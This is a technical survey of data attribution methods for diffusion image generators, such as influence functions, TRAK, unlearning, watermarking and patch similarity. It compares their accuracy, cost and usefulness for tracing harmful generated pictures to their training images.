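A very simple model is a single number $\theta$ that estimates the mean of some data. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number $x$ is $(\theta-x)^2$, the average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\theta^*=4$. Removing the 10 and recalculating the mean lowers the estimate to 2.

For the influence function, the gradient of the loss on 10 is $2(4-10)=-12$, and the Hessian is the second derivative of the average loss, which is 2. The measurement is $\theta$ itself, so the predicted change is

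$$\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-12)=-1.5$$

The formula predicts that the estimate will fall from 4 to 2.5, but it actually falls to 2. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers. After the 10 is removed, only three numbers contribute to the curvature, so the estimate moves further. Dividing the predicted change of $-1.5$ by $1-\tfrac14$ corrects for this and gives the actual change of $-2$. Statisticians call the $\tfrac14$ the leverage of the removed number.

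| Number removed | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

Every prediction is too small, but they are all in the right order, and the order is enough to find which number matters most.

The method estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores. For removing both 3 and 10, it predicts a change of $0.25-1.5=-1.25$, but the mean actually falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. In this example, the error grows with the share of the data removed. This is a concern for tracing harmful images because an investigator often wants to know about a whole category of training images.

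### Replacing the Hessian with random projections

The Hessian was a single number in the example, but a network's Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a small image generator with 35.7 million weights, whose Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 5 million gigabytes, and inverting the matrix would be even harder. The calculation is also numerically unstable for deep networks, so tiny rounding errors can produce very different scores.

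In 2023 Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, which makes the calculation affordable by shortening the gradients. They designed it for classifiers, but with a diffusion model it works like this:

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss for each training image, averaging over several noise levels.
2. It multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix. In Zheng and colleagues' main tests, this shortened the gradient from 35.7 million numbers to 32,768.
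3. It builds a small square matrix from the shortened gradients and inverts that matrix in place of the Hessian.
4. It computes and shortens the gradient for the generated picture, and combines it with each training image's shortened gradient.

If $\phi(x)$ is the shortened gradient for image $x$, and $\Phi$ is a table with the shortened gradients of all training images as its rows, the score of training image $x_i$ for the generated picture $x$ is

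$$\text{score}_i=\phi(x)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

This has the same structure as the influence function. Each of the 32,768 numbers is a random mixture of all 35.7 million original numbers. Such mixtures roughly preserve the angles between gradients, so two images whose gradients point in similar directions still have similar gradients after the mixing. The matrix in step 3 has about a billion entries and takes up 4 gigabytes.

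TRAK can also average scores from several separately trained models, which reduces the effect of chance in any one training run but requires much more computation.

### Measuring accuracy by retraining

To find out whether the scores are any good, researchers compare them with real retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well the scores predict the behaviour of models trained on parts of the data. Zheng and colleagues calculated it as follows:

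1. They drew 64 random subsets, each containing half the training images, and trained three models on each.
2. They measured each model's loss on a target picture and averaged the three results for each subset.
3. They added up the influence scores of the images in each subset to get a predicted value.
4. They ranked the subsets by predicted value and by actual value, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

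Suppose that there are only four subsets:

| Subset | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With $n$ subsets, and $d$ standing for each difference in rank, the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. But with only four subsets, a random ranking would score 0.8 or more one time in six, so researchers use many more. They usually write the LDS as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%. An LDS of 25% means that a method's predicted ranking agrees only weakly with the real one, not that the method is right a quarter of the time.

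Calculating the LDS this way took 192 training runs for each dataset. That many runs is practical only for small models or short fine-tunes, so nobody knows what these methods would score on a web-scale generator.

### Attributing separate denoising steps

TRAK estimates how training examples affect a single number, such as a classifier's confidence. A diffusion model produces a whole picture over many steps, and different training images may matter at different steps, so Georgiev and colleagues calculate separate scores for each step. At a given step, they estimate the final picture from the partly denoised one, add noise to the estimate, and measure the model's loss on the result. They then run TRAK on that loss.

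This can show when a feature appears. In their horse example, most of the change from "could be anything" to "almost certainly a horse" happened between steps 650 and 500 of 1,000, counting down to the finished picture. An investigator interested in the horse would therefore look at the scores for those steps. The same training image can push towards the final picture at an early step and away from it at a later one, and a single overall score would hide this.

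Georgiev and colleagues also limited the calculation to one region of a picture and found training images relevant to the object in that region. An investigator could in principle trace the face in a harmful picture separately from the scene.

To check the scores, they removed up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring training images for each of 50 pictures from each of two models, then retrained the model. Removing these images changed the model's output more than removing the images that looked most like the picture. However, the scores required a lot of computation because they came from 100 trained models for one dataset and 50 for the other.

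*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) also tracks how a feature develops inside the network. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image might have supplied the dog and another the style, even if both had the same overall score. To separate these contributions, the method runs the network twice on the same noisy image, using captions that differ in only one feature, and records the difference in the network's internal signals.

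The researchers tested this on a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but no red triangles. When the model generated red triangles, the top-ranked training image was either red or a triangle about 91% of the time. This main test checked only whether the top-ranked images shared a feature with the generated one, which is weaker evidence of influence than retraining the model without them.

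### Choosing what to measure

Most of these methods estimate how removing an image would change the loss, which training minimises. Zheng and colleagues tried other measurements, and several worked much better despite having no theoretical justification.

They called the resulting method D-TRAK. Instead of the gap between the model's guess and the true noise, it uses only the size of the guess:

$$\text{TRAK: }\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\qquad\qquad\text{D-TRAK: }\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

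The second quantity ignores the true noise $\epsilon$, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Yet on CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 small photographs of cars and horses, using it raised the LDS for generated pictures from 15.9% to 25.7%. Zheng and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two measurements, and the ordinary loss performed worst. They suggest that the size of the guess preserves more information about how the guess depends on the weights, but admit that they have no satisfactory explanation.

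*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose the true noise at one point is 5, the original model predicts 4 and the retrained model predicts 6. Both are wrong by 1, so the loss is the same, although the predictions differ by 2. D-TRAK would detect this change, because the squared prediction rises from 16 to 36. But it would miss a change from 4 to −4, because both squares are 16.

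Their method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), estimates the difference between the two models' guesses directly:

$$\text{score}_i\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{\text{without }i}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

It approximates the retrained model's prediction using a method like the one above, including the correction for leverage. The score is a squared distance, so it shows how far removing an image would move the output, but not whether the image had pushed the output towards the final picture or away from it.

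Lin and colleagues tested their argument on 60 generated pictures. They removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model and generated each picture again. The change in the picture correlated at 0.485 with the change in the model's predictions, but at only 0.257 with the change in loss. This supports their argument, although a correlation of 0.485 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the pictures unexplained.

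The table gives the LDS for generated pictures when each gradient method used 100 noise levels and a single trained model. It also includes CLIP similarity, which only compares how pictures look, as a reference point. The figures come from tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (50,000) | ArtBench-2 (5,000) | ArtBench-5 (12,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
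| CLIP similarity | 4.0% | 1.7% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Georgiev and colleagues' method | 12.2% | 7.3% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| TRAK | 15.9% | 10.3% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| D-TRAK | 25.7% | 16.1% | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| DAS | 30.7% | 23.7% | 32.3% | 32.8% |

Georgiev and colleagues' method is at a disadvantage here because they designed it for separate steps and averaged it over many models. Visual similarity does badly on every dataset, which confirms that resemblance is a poor guide to influence. Even the best score in the table is only about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking.

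The LDS in these tests also measures how well the scores predict the loss, the quantity Lin and colleagues object to. They kept it to make the comparison with D-TRAK fair. DAS's lead is therefore good evidence that it predicts the loss better, but not that it predicts changes in the image better.

For the two ArtBench datasets of paintings, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and traced pictures only to the fine-tuning images. Those results are relevant to an investigator who has seized a fine-tuned model and its training images, but they don't show whether a picture can be traced to the billions of images used to train the base model.

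### What the calculation costs

None of the scores in the table required retraining, but they still took a lot of computation. Scoring CIFAR-10's 50,000 images at 100 noise levels takes 5 million gradient calculations. That is about half as many as it took to train Zheng and colleagues' model, which went through the images 200 times, for a total of 10 million.

For a dataset of two billion images, the same procedure would take 200 billion gradient calculations, and the shortened gradients would fill about 260 terabytes. The developer would need to do most of this work only once, because it could store the gradients and reuse them for every new picture.

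D-TRAK with 10 noise levels beat TRAK with 100 on all four datasets, using about a tenth of the computation. To reduce computation, Lin and colleagues tried scoring only the 1,000 training images that CLIP rated most similar to the generated image. Investigators should be careful with this shortcut, because it can't find influential images that don't resemble the output. If a harmful scene combines features from dissimilar photographs, CLIP may discard the images that mattered.

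Outsiders usually cannot run any of these methods on a commercial generator, because they need both the weights and the training images.

### Approximating the curvature with K-FAC

Random projection throws away information, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how long the shortened gradients must be for a large network. They instead keep the full gradients and simplify the Hessian with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC).

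K-FAC ignores interactions between the network's layers. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 2 million entries in total, and a computer can invert them separately.

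On small datasets, K-FAC had a higher LDS than TRAK in every test, and it beat D-TRAK when Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the ordinary loss as the measurement. When they retrained models without the top-scoring 2% or 10% of images, removing K-FAC's picks increased the loss on the generated picture the most. The experiments ran on a single high-end graphics processor, but comparing a picture with each training image takes more computation than in TRAK because the gradients are so long.

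K-FAC is also easier to use. All these methods add a small number, called damping, to the curvature matrix so that it has a stable inverse. TRAK and D-TRAK can fail completely if this number is too small, and finding a good value requires the retraining that these methods were meant to avoid. With K-FAC, almost any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) combines K-FAC with the idea behind DAS. Its method, TID, estimates how the model's output would change, and adds the same noise to the training image and the generated picture before comparing their gradients. The researchers tested TID by removing images instead of calculating the LDS. For a fixed set of generated pictures, they removed the top-scoring 2% of training images for each one, all at once, then retrained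 the model and generated the pictures again from the same noise.

The results below are the probability that a picture changed more after this removal than after removing the same number of random images. A method no better than chance would score 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
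| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TIDE is a small network that learns to reproduce TID's rankings from the generator's internal signals. Once trained, it traces a picture in milliseconds, faster than the generator can produce one, but it works only for the model and dataset it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, an unlearning method did slightly better than both TID and TIDE. It makes the model unlearn the picture, then checks which training images the model performs worse on.

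The gradient methods lead by much less on MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, where D-TRAK barely beats CLIP similarity. MS-COCO is the closest of the three datasets to a commercial generator's training data, so the large leads on the other two may not carry over to commercial generators.

Liu and colleagues also changed one part of TID at a time. Measuring the loss instead of the output reduced its accuracy by 9.3%, which supports Lin and colleagues' objection more directly than the LDS results do. Adding different noise to each image reduced it by almost as much. The leverage correction, which made the difference between 2.5 and 2 in the four-number example, changed the result by less than 1%. This is less surprising given that the correction in the example multiplied every prediction by the same factor and left their order unchanged.

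The two K-FAC papers reach different conclusions about how to estimate the curvature. Mlodozeniec and colleagues got slightly better results by calculating it from noise sampled around the model's own predictions, while Liu and colleagues found that a similar approach reduced accuracy by 5.1%. They used different networks and tests, so both findings may be correct for the setups they tested. The difference suggests that a method's ranking on one benchmark is a weak reason to choose it for a different model.

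### Whether the scores estimate retraining

A more basic objection is that influence functions may not estimate the effects of retraining at all in deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) compared influence estimates for classifiers with the results of actual retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and their accuracy varied from image to image.

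In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues examined why influence estimates can differ from the results of retraining. A retrained network starts again from random weights and can end up with different final weights, whereas the influence formula considers only small changes to the finished weights. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers usually stop earlier. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates are often good predictions of how the finished model would change if someone nudged it to do worse on one training image while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

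They argue that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled images. That is a reasonable defence if a developer wants a list of images to inspect, but it doesn't help much if a court wants to know what the model would have produced without a particular photograph, because that is a question about retraining.

Supporters of gradient methods can also point to removal tests, in which researchers took out the top-scoring images and retrained the model from scratch. This changed the generated pictures far more than taking out random images did, so the scores do contain information about the effects of retraining, even if the theory behind them is disputed. In Zheng and colleagues' test on CIFAR-2, the typical similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.881 after removing the images D-TRAK scored highest and 0.943 after removing those TRAK scored highest, on a scale where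 1 means identical.

But that test removed 1,000 of the 5,000 training images. Liu and colleagues also removed the top-scoring training images for many generated pictures at once. These results show that a high-scoring group of images matters, but an investigator can't conclude from them that a picture would have been different without the one photograph at the top of its list.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that their own method often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated picture, when in practice removing images nearly always raised it. They also found that, for large enough training sets, the model's probability of generating a given picture hardly changed, whichever half of the data they removed. This fits Kadkhodaie and colleagues' finding that models trained on separate sets of faces drew nearly identical pictures. In such cases no single image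 has much influence, so a better formula wouldn't help. The method would still rank the training images, and the top-ranked one might look responsible for the generated picture.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are useful for exploring a model and choosing which data to keep, but need more work before anyone relies on their numerical predictions in a copyright case. Liu and colleagues warn that influence scores alone do not establish copying. If the model is a fine-tune, an investigator can check the highest-scoring images by repeating the fine-tuning without them.

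## Estimating influence by unlearning, monitoring and watermarking

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. It takes far less work than retraining, so researchers also use it to estimate which training images contributed to a generated image. Other methods record influence during training, or mark the training images beforehand so the marks show up in the output. A few compare images without using the model.

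### Forgetting the generated picture

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) make the model forget the generated picture, as if it had been a training image, and then check which training images the model handles worse than before. This reverses the more obvious method, which is to make the model forget each training image separately and check each time whether it has become worse at denoising the generated picture.

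The reversed method is much faster because it unlearns only once and then measures the loss on each training photograph. Unlearning one picture took about two minutes, so unlearning each of the 118,287 photographs in the training set would have taken about 164 days.

The reversal works because influence is roughly symmetrical. If $\hat{x}$ is the generated picture, the unlearning step and the score for training image $i$ are

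$$\theta'=\theta^*+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\ell_{\hat{x}}(\theta^*),\qquad \text{score}_i=\ell_i(\theta')-\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. $F$ is the Fisher information, which estimates how much each weight matters to the training data as a whole and takes the place of the Hessian. For a very small step, the score is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{\hat{x}}(\theta^*)$$

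This is the influence function with the two gradients swapped, which doesn't change the result. Unlike the influence function, the method can take larger steps and measures the new loss directly instead of predicting it from the gradient.

In the four-number model from the previous section, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model's estimate is their mean, 4. Suppose the "picture" to trace is the number 9. Unlearning it moves the estimate away from 9, say to 3.5. The table compares the resulting scores with the actual change in the loss on 9 when each number is removed and the mean recalculated.

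| Training number | Change in its loss after unlearning 9 | Change in the loss on 9 after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6.25 | +24.00 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −3.22 |
| 2 | −1.75 | −6.22 |
| 1 | −2.75 | −9.00 |

The sizes differ, but the order is the same, and one unlearning step was enough to rank all four numbers.

In a real network, raising the loss on the generated picture alone damages what the model has learned about everything else. The Fisher information limits this damage by keeping changes small in the weights that matter most to other images. Wang and colleagues also got better results by changing only the parts of the cross-attention layers that process the caption.

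The researchers tested the method on a model trained on MS-COCO. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-scoring training images, retrained the model from scratch and tried to generate the picture again. Removing the top 500 images raised the loss on the picture as much as removing about 57,500 random ones. When D-TRAK chose the 500 images, the equivalent figure was 55,800. It was 44,300 for DINO, a network that only compares how images look. All the experiments on the MS-COCO models took about 77,000 hours of processor time.

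D-TRAK did better when the team compared the pictures themselves. Removing 500 images produced an average squared pixel difference of 0.059 when the images were selected by D-TRAK, 0.051 when they were selected by unlearning and 0.041 when they were selected at random. Unlearning is slightly better at predicting the loss, but it isn't clearly better at finding the images that change the picture.

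Like Georgiev and colleagues' method, this one can trace a single region of an image. In a picture of a motorcycle beside a stop sign, it found different training images for each object.

### Turning slow scores into a quick search

Measuring the loss on every training image is slow. The 2024 paper reports about 20 hours for MS-COCO, and a later test by the same team took 2.28 hours per picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang and colleagues train a small network to imitate the slow method:

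1. They generate 5,000 pictures and, for each one, use DINO to select the 10,000 training images that look most similar.
2. An improved version of the unlearning method, which uses a form of K-FAC, ranks those images by influence.
3. The small network learns to convert images and captions into embeddings, so that a generated picture's embedding is closest to those of its most influential training images.
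4. To trace a new picture, a program computes its embedding and looks up the nearest ones in a stored index.

A search takes 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture, and is about 440,000 times faster than the unlearning method it imitates. The index takes up 354 megabytes, whereas D-TRAK's stored gradients take up 30 gigabytes, more than the training images.

The quick search is somewhat less accurate than the slow method. When the team removed the top 500 images and retrained the model, the quick search achieved about 76% of the slow method's advantage over random removal, as measured by the loss. The same image and text features achieved 59% without the extra training. The extra training made little difference to how much the regenerated pictures changed, and that difference was within the margin of error.

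Wang and colleagues also applied the search to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model was too expensive, so they could test only whether the quick search agreed with the slow method, not whether either was right. They searched LAION-400M, but Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B, so the search could miss influential images that are only in the larger dataset.

The search only ranks images, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the top image had a large effect or almost none.

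### Unlearning a whole group

An investigator may want to know whether a model could have made a picture without any of its training images of a certain kind, such as nudity. Adding up scores for individual images can misjudge this, so Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, unlearn each group as a whole:

1. They divide the training set into groups.
2. For each group, they make a copy of the finished model and train it briefly to forget that group while keeping its predictions for the other images the same.
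3. They measure how much worse each copy explains the generated picture than the original model does, using an estimate of the probability that the model would produce it.
4. The group whose removal makes the picture hardest to explain gets the highest score.

The copies can be reused for any number of pictures. Forgetting a group is harder when the model uses captions. A model that never trained on an art style wouldn't have seen captions describing it either, so it's unclear how the copy should respond to a prompt for that style. GUDA trains the copy to respond as the original would if the prompt described the same subject in another style.

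To check the results, Murata and colleagues retrained a model with each group left out in turn, then counted how often each method ranked the same group first as retraining did. The first test used 2,048 generated pictures and CIFAR-10, where the groups are ten classes such as cars and horses. The second used 320 pictures and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 art styles, 16 of which were candidates.

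| Method | CIFAR-10: correct top group | Total time | Art styles: correct top group | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min | 45.6% | 8 h 54 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min | not tested | not tested |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min | 33.8% | under 1 min |
| Unlearning the picture | not tested | not tested | 4.7% | 158 h 33 min |
| Retraining | the reference | 207 h 47 min | the reference | 46 h 8 min |

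On CIFAR-10, GUDA beat DAS by only about 22 pictures out of 2,048, so its main advantage there is speed. Its lead over CLIP similarity is larger, especially for art styles, but it still identified the wrong style more than half the time. In the art test, both GUDA and the retraining reference started from Stable Diffusion's existing weights, so the scores measure only the influence of the fine-tuning images and exclude anything the base model had already learned about a style.

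GUDA assumes that each image belongs to exactly one group, which is a problem for harmful content. A holiday photograph of a child in swimwear belongs with both the pictures of children and those of swimwear, and a model may have needed both groups to produce a sexualised picture of a child. GUDA also requires sorting the whole training set into groups first, and any images a classifier puts in the wrong group will distort the result.

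### Mirrored unlearning

Forgetting the generated picture instead of the training images is also called "mirrored unlearning". Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) try to make it more reliable in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. Their method, MUCS, continues ordinary training on the dataset while raising the loss on the generated picture. It stops when the model denoises that picture almost as badly as a network with random weights, so the number of steps depends on the picture.

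MUCS then measures each training image's loss before and after unlearning, and calculates

$$\text{score}_i=\text{average of }\frac{\ell_i^{\text{after}}-\ell_i^{\text{before}}}{\ell_i^{\text{after}}+\ell_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Dividing by the sum makes a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 count for more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. MUCS averages over 100 samples of noise and uses the same samples for both models and every training image. Using different noise for each measurement reduced accuracy by 19%, far more than changing any other part of the method did.

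They tested it by removing the top-scoring 2% of training images for each generated picture, 20 pictures at a time, and retraining the model. The results are again the probability that a picture changed more than it did when they removed random training images, here averaged over four ways of comparing pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Minutes per picture on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
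| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 | 56.5 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 | 113.9 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 | 0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues' unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 87.9 |

MUCS had the highest average accuracy on each of the three datasets and took about half as long as DAS on MS-COCO. However, it has no clear advantage over the best gradient method. In Liu and colleagues' similar test, TID scored higher than MUCS did here on ArtBench-10 and MS-COCO, but lower on CIFAR-10. DAS's scores differ by up to 0.04 between the two tests, so most of these gaps are too small to show which method is better.

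More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues' method did little better than chance, even though it had beaten D-TRAK at predicting the loss in their own tests. Serrà and colleagues found that it kept returning the same training images for different pictures. On ArtBench-10, the lists it returned for any two pictures shared about 40% of their images, compared with 2% for random lists.

The setup may explain part of the disagreement. The CIFAR-10 model used no captions, so it lacked the caption-processing layers that worked best in the original tests. The researchers also tuned the older method on CIFAR-10 only. In the GUDA test, the method had to identify a group, although it was designed to score individual images. Both unfavourable results come from teams at Sony AI that were presenting rival methods, but they still suggest that the method depends heavily on its settings. An investigator would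 have to test it on the model under investigation before relying on it. Fast Data Attribution needs the same check because it learned its rankings from a version of this method.

### Recording influence during fine-tuning

All these methods try to reconstruct what happened in training after it has finished. A program can instead record fine-tuning as it happens. *MONTRAGE*, by Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, starts with a set of prompts chosen before fine-tuning and tracks how the model's internal representation of each prompt changes. The model trains on one image at a time, so if a training step on photograph 7 shifts a prompt's representation by 0.3, MONTRAGE adds 0.3 to photograph 7's score for that prompt.

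The result is a table with a row for each training image and a column for each prompt. A second network learns from this table to score pictures made from other prompts. The monitoring takes fairly little computation because MONTRAGE doesn't have to generate complete pictures during training.

Brokman and colleagues tested it on fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, using 101 concepts with 3 to 15 images each and 50 artists' styles. It was better than D-TRAK and an earlier similarity method at finding training images of the right concept, especially when a picture combined two concepts. Within a single concept, it reached high accuracy more often than the other methods, but had no advantage at lower accuracy levels.

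One weakness is that MONTRAGE adds up the size of each change and ignores its direction. If one photograph shifts a representation and the next shifts it back, both add to the score, although together they changed nothing. The score is therefore better described as a record of which images caused changes during training than as an estimate of what would have happened without them.

MONTRAGE also has to be running before fine-tuning starts. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could require it and then show which uploaded photographs shaped a harmful picture, but someone who fine-tunes a model at home to make abuse images has no reason to install it.

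### Marking the training images

*ProMark*, by Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues, traces generated images using watermarks added to the training images. The developer divides the dataset into groups, such as artists, objects or suppliers, and gives the images in each group a faint watermark that encodes a different 160-bit string. During training, a decoder tries to read the string from the model's output, and an extra term in the loss penalises the model when the string is wrong. The finished model adds a watermark to every image it generates, and the decoder matches it to the closest group.

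ProMark identified the right group for 83% to 100% of images across five datasets when using faint watermarks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it scored 83%, while the best similarity method scored 63%. It was still right 82% of the time with 65,536 groups of stock images and a model trained on only 24 images per group.

Most of these tests were lenient, however. ProMark added the correct watermark to a real image, mixed in noise and had the model remove the noise, so traces of the watermark may have remained in the input. A fairer test used 10,000 new images from a model that takes a category as its prompt. ProMark matched 87% of them to the requested category, compared with 50% for the best similarity method.

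The watermarks also reduce picture quality. A standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, on which lower is better, rose by about a third, from 13.28 to 17.63. Asnani and colleagues nevertheless call this loss of quality negligible.

Asnani and colleagues go too far when they also argue that ProMark demonstrates causation, where other methods only infer it from similarity. The extra loss term teaches the model to label its output with the right group, so a picture of a lizard gets the lizard watermark. This doesn't show that the model would have failed to draw the lizard without that group's images. It might have learned enough from lizards in other groups, and they did not test this by retraining a model without one of the groups.

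Without the extra loss term, accuracy on 100 groups of stock images fell from 100% to 2%, barely better than guessing. ProMark therefore depends on the developer's cooperation, and a photographer can't use it just by marking her own pictures. The developer also has to choose the groups before training. Nobody would knowingly mark CSAM and train on it, but a developer could give each website or data supplier its own watermark. The watermark detected in a harmful picture might then show which source's images to check first.

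### Comparing images without the model

Someone who has the training images but not the model can still look for an image's likely sources. Comparing whole images with CLIP or DINO can miss the sources of a picture assembled from parts of many photographs. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares small patches instead.

Their method is based on a theoretical model of denoising. In that model, a perfectly trained network denoises a picture by averaging the training images, giving more weight to those that fit the noisy picture best. This produces only copies, but a network that averages small patches instead can combine pieces of different images into something new, which is closer to what real generators do. Zhao and colleagues use the weights in this average as influence scores. For one noisy patch of the generated picture, the weight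 of training patch $u$ is

$$w(u)=\frac{e^{-d(u)/(2(1-\bar\alpha_t))}}{\sum_v e^{-d(v)/(2(1-\bar\alpha_t))}}$$

where $d(u)$ is the squared difference between the noisy patch and the training patch, after dimming the training patch to match the noise level. The sum covers every patch in the training set. Suppose there are only two training patches, with squared differences of 2 and 4, and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. The closer patch then gets a weight of 88% and the other gets 12%.

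For each patch of the picture, the method adds up the weights of the best-matching patches in each training image. It then sums these totals over the whole picture and averages them over several noise levels. It also compares shrunken patches to capture the broader layout. Zhao and colleagues report that its LDS is close to that of gradient methods and well above that of other methods that don't use the model.

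The method produces the same scores for every model trained on the same dataset, even if the models behave differently because one was trained briefly and another until it began to memorise images. The scores can help identify which images in a dataset to examine, but they aren't evidence of what a particular model learned from them.

### Who could run each method in a dispute

In a dispute over a harmful picture, the developer often holds the model's weights and the training images, and has an interest in the outcome. A court could order it to give an independent expert access to both. If the model is open and the dataset is public, the expert might not need the developer's help, but would still need legal authority to handle any CSAM, including the generated picture.

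The methods that score training images one by one need the image files, so they also cannot score deleted images, including any CSAM that the developer has removed. Fast Data Attribution could still identify a deleted image if its embedding remained in the index, but nobody could repeat the slower calculation to check the result.

| Method | Weights | Gradients | Full dataset | Control of training | Who could supply the result |
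|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution by unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The developer, or an expert with the model and dataset |
| Fast Data Attribution | To build the index | To build the index | To build the index | No | The developer, or anyone it allows to search the index |
| GUDA | Yes | Yes | Yes, sorted into groups | No | The developer, or an expert with the model and sorted dataset |
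| MUCS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The developer, or an expert with the model and dataset |
| MONTRAGE | During fine-tuning | Only for ordinary training | Fine-tuning images only | Yes, during fine-tuning | The person or company that fine-tuned the model |
| ProMark | During training | During training | Yes, to add watermarks | Yes, before and during training | The developer, or anyone with its decoder and list of watermarks |
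| Patch similarity | No | No | Yes | No | Anyone who may lawfully hold the dataset |

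## How far attribution results can be trusted

All methods that score training images produce a ranked list, and anyone using it needs to know whether the top images actually influenced the output. The direct check is to retrain the model without those images, but this takes too much compute for a web-scale generator. Researchers have therefore built small tests where the right answer is known, and have studied whether a right answer still exists when the training set is very large.

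### Hiding a known image among a million

The best-known test is the customisation benchmark that Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. Instead of searching for an influential image, they add one themselves:

1. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion on one photograph of an object, or on a few images in the same artistic style. This takes about six minutes.
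2. They use the fine-tuned model to generate pictures of the object, or in the style, from many different prompts.
3. They hide the fine-tuning images among a million random images from LAION-400M.
4. They use an attribution method to rank all the images for each generated picture, and count how many of the fine-tuning images appear in the top ten.

The benchmark covers more than 18,000 fine-tuned models and 4 million generated pictures. A random ranking would put about 0.001% of the fine-tuning images in the top ten. Networks that only compare how images look put 19% to 55% of them in the top ten for objects and 17% to 23% for styles, depending on the network. Training the networks on part of the benchmark improved these results. A network designed to detect copies did poorly, because a new prompt can change nearly everything about how an object looks.

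The benchmark's known answers are incomplete. If someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on one photograph of a cat, the model still uses what it learned from all the cats in its original training set. A method that ranks one of those other cats first may be right, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their answers as "noisy but informative".

A bigger limitation is that the benchmark tests fine-tuning on a few images, not the original training on billions. To see how much this matters, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on larger sets of unrelated photographs. They then correlated the networks' results on these sets with their benchmark results.

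| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Correlation with benchmark results |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

With up to 100 photographs, a network that did well on the benchmark usually did well on the larger set too, but with 1,000, its benchmark result barely predicted how well it would do. The paper calls the correlation "less prominent", but at 0.10 it is very weak.

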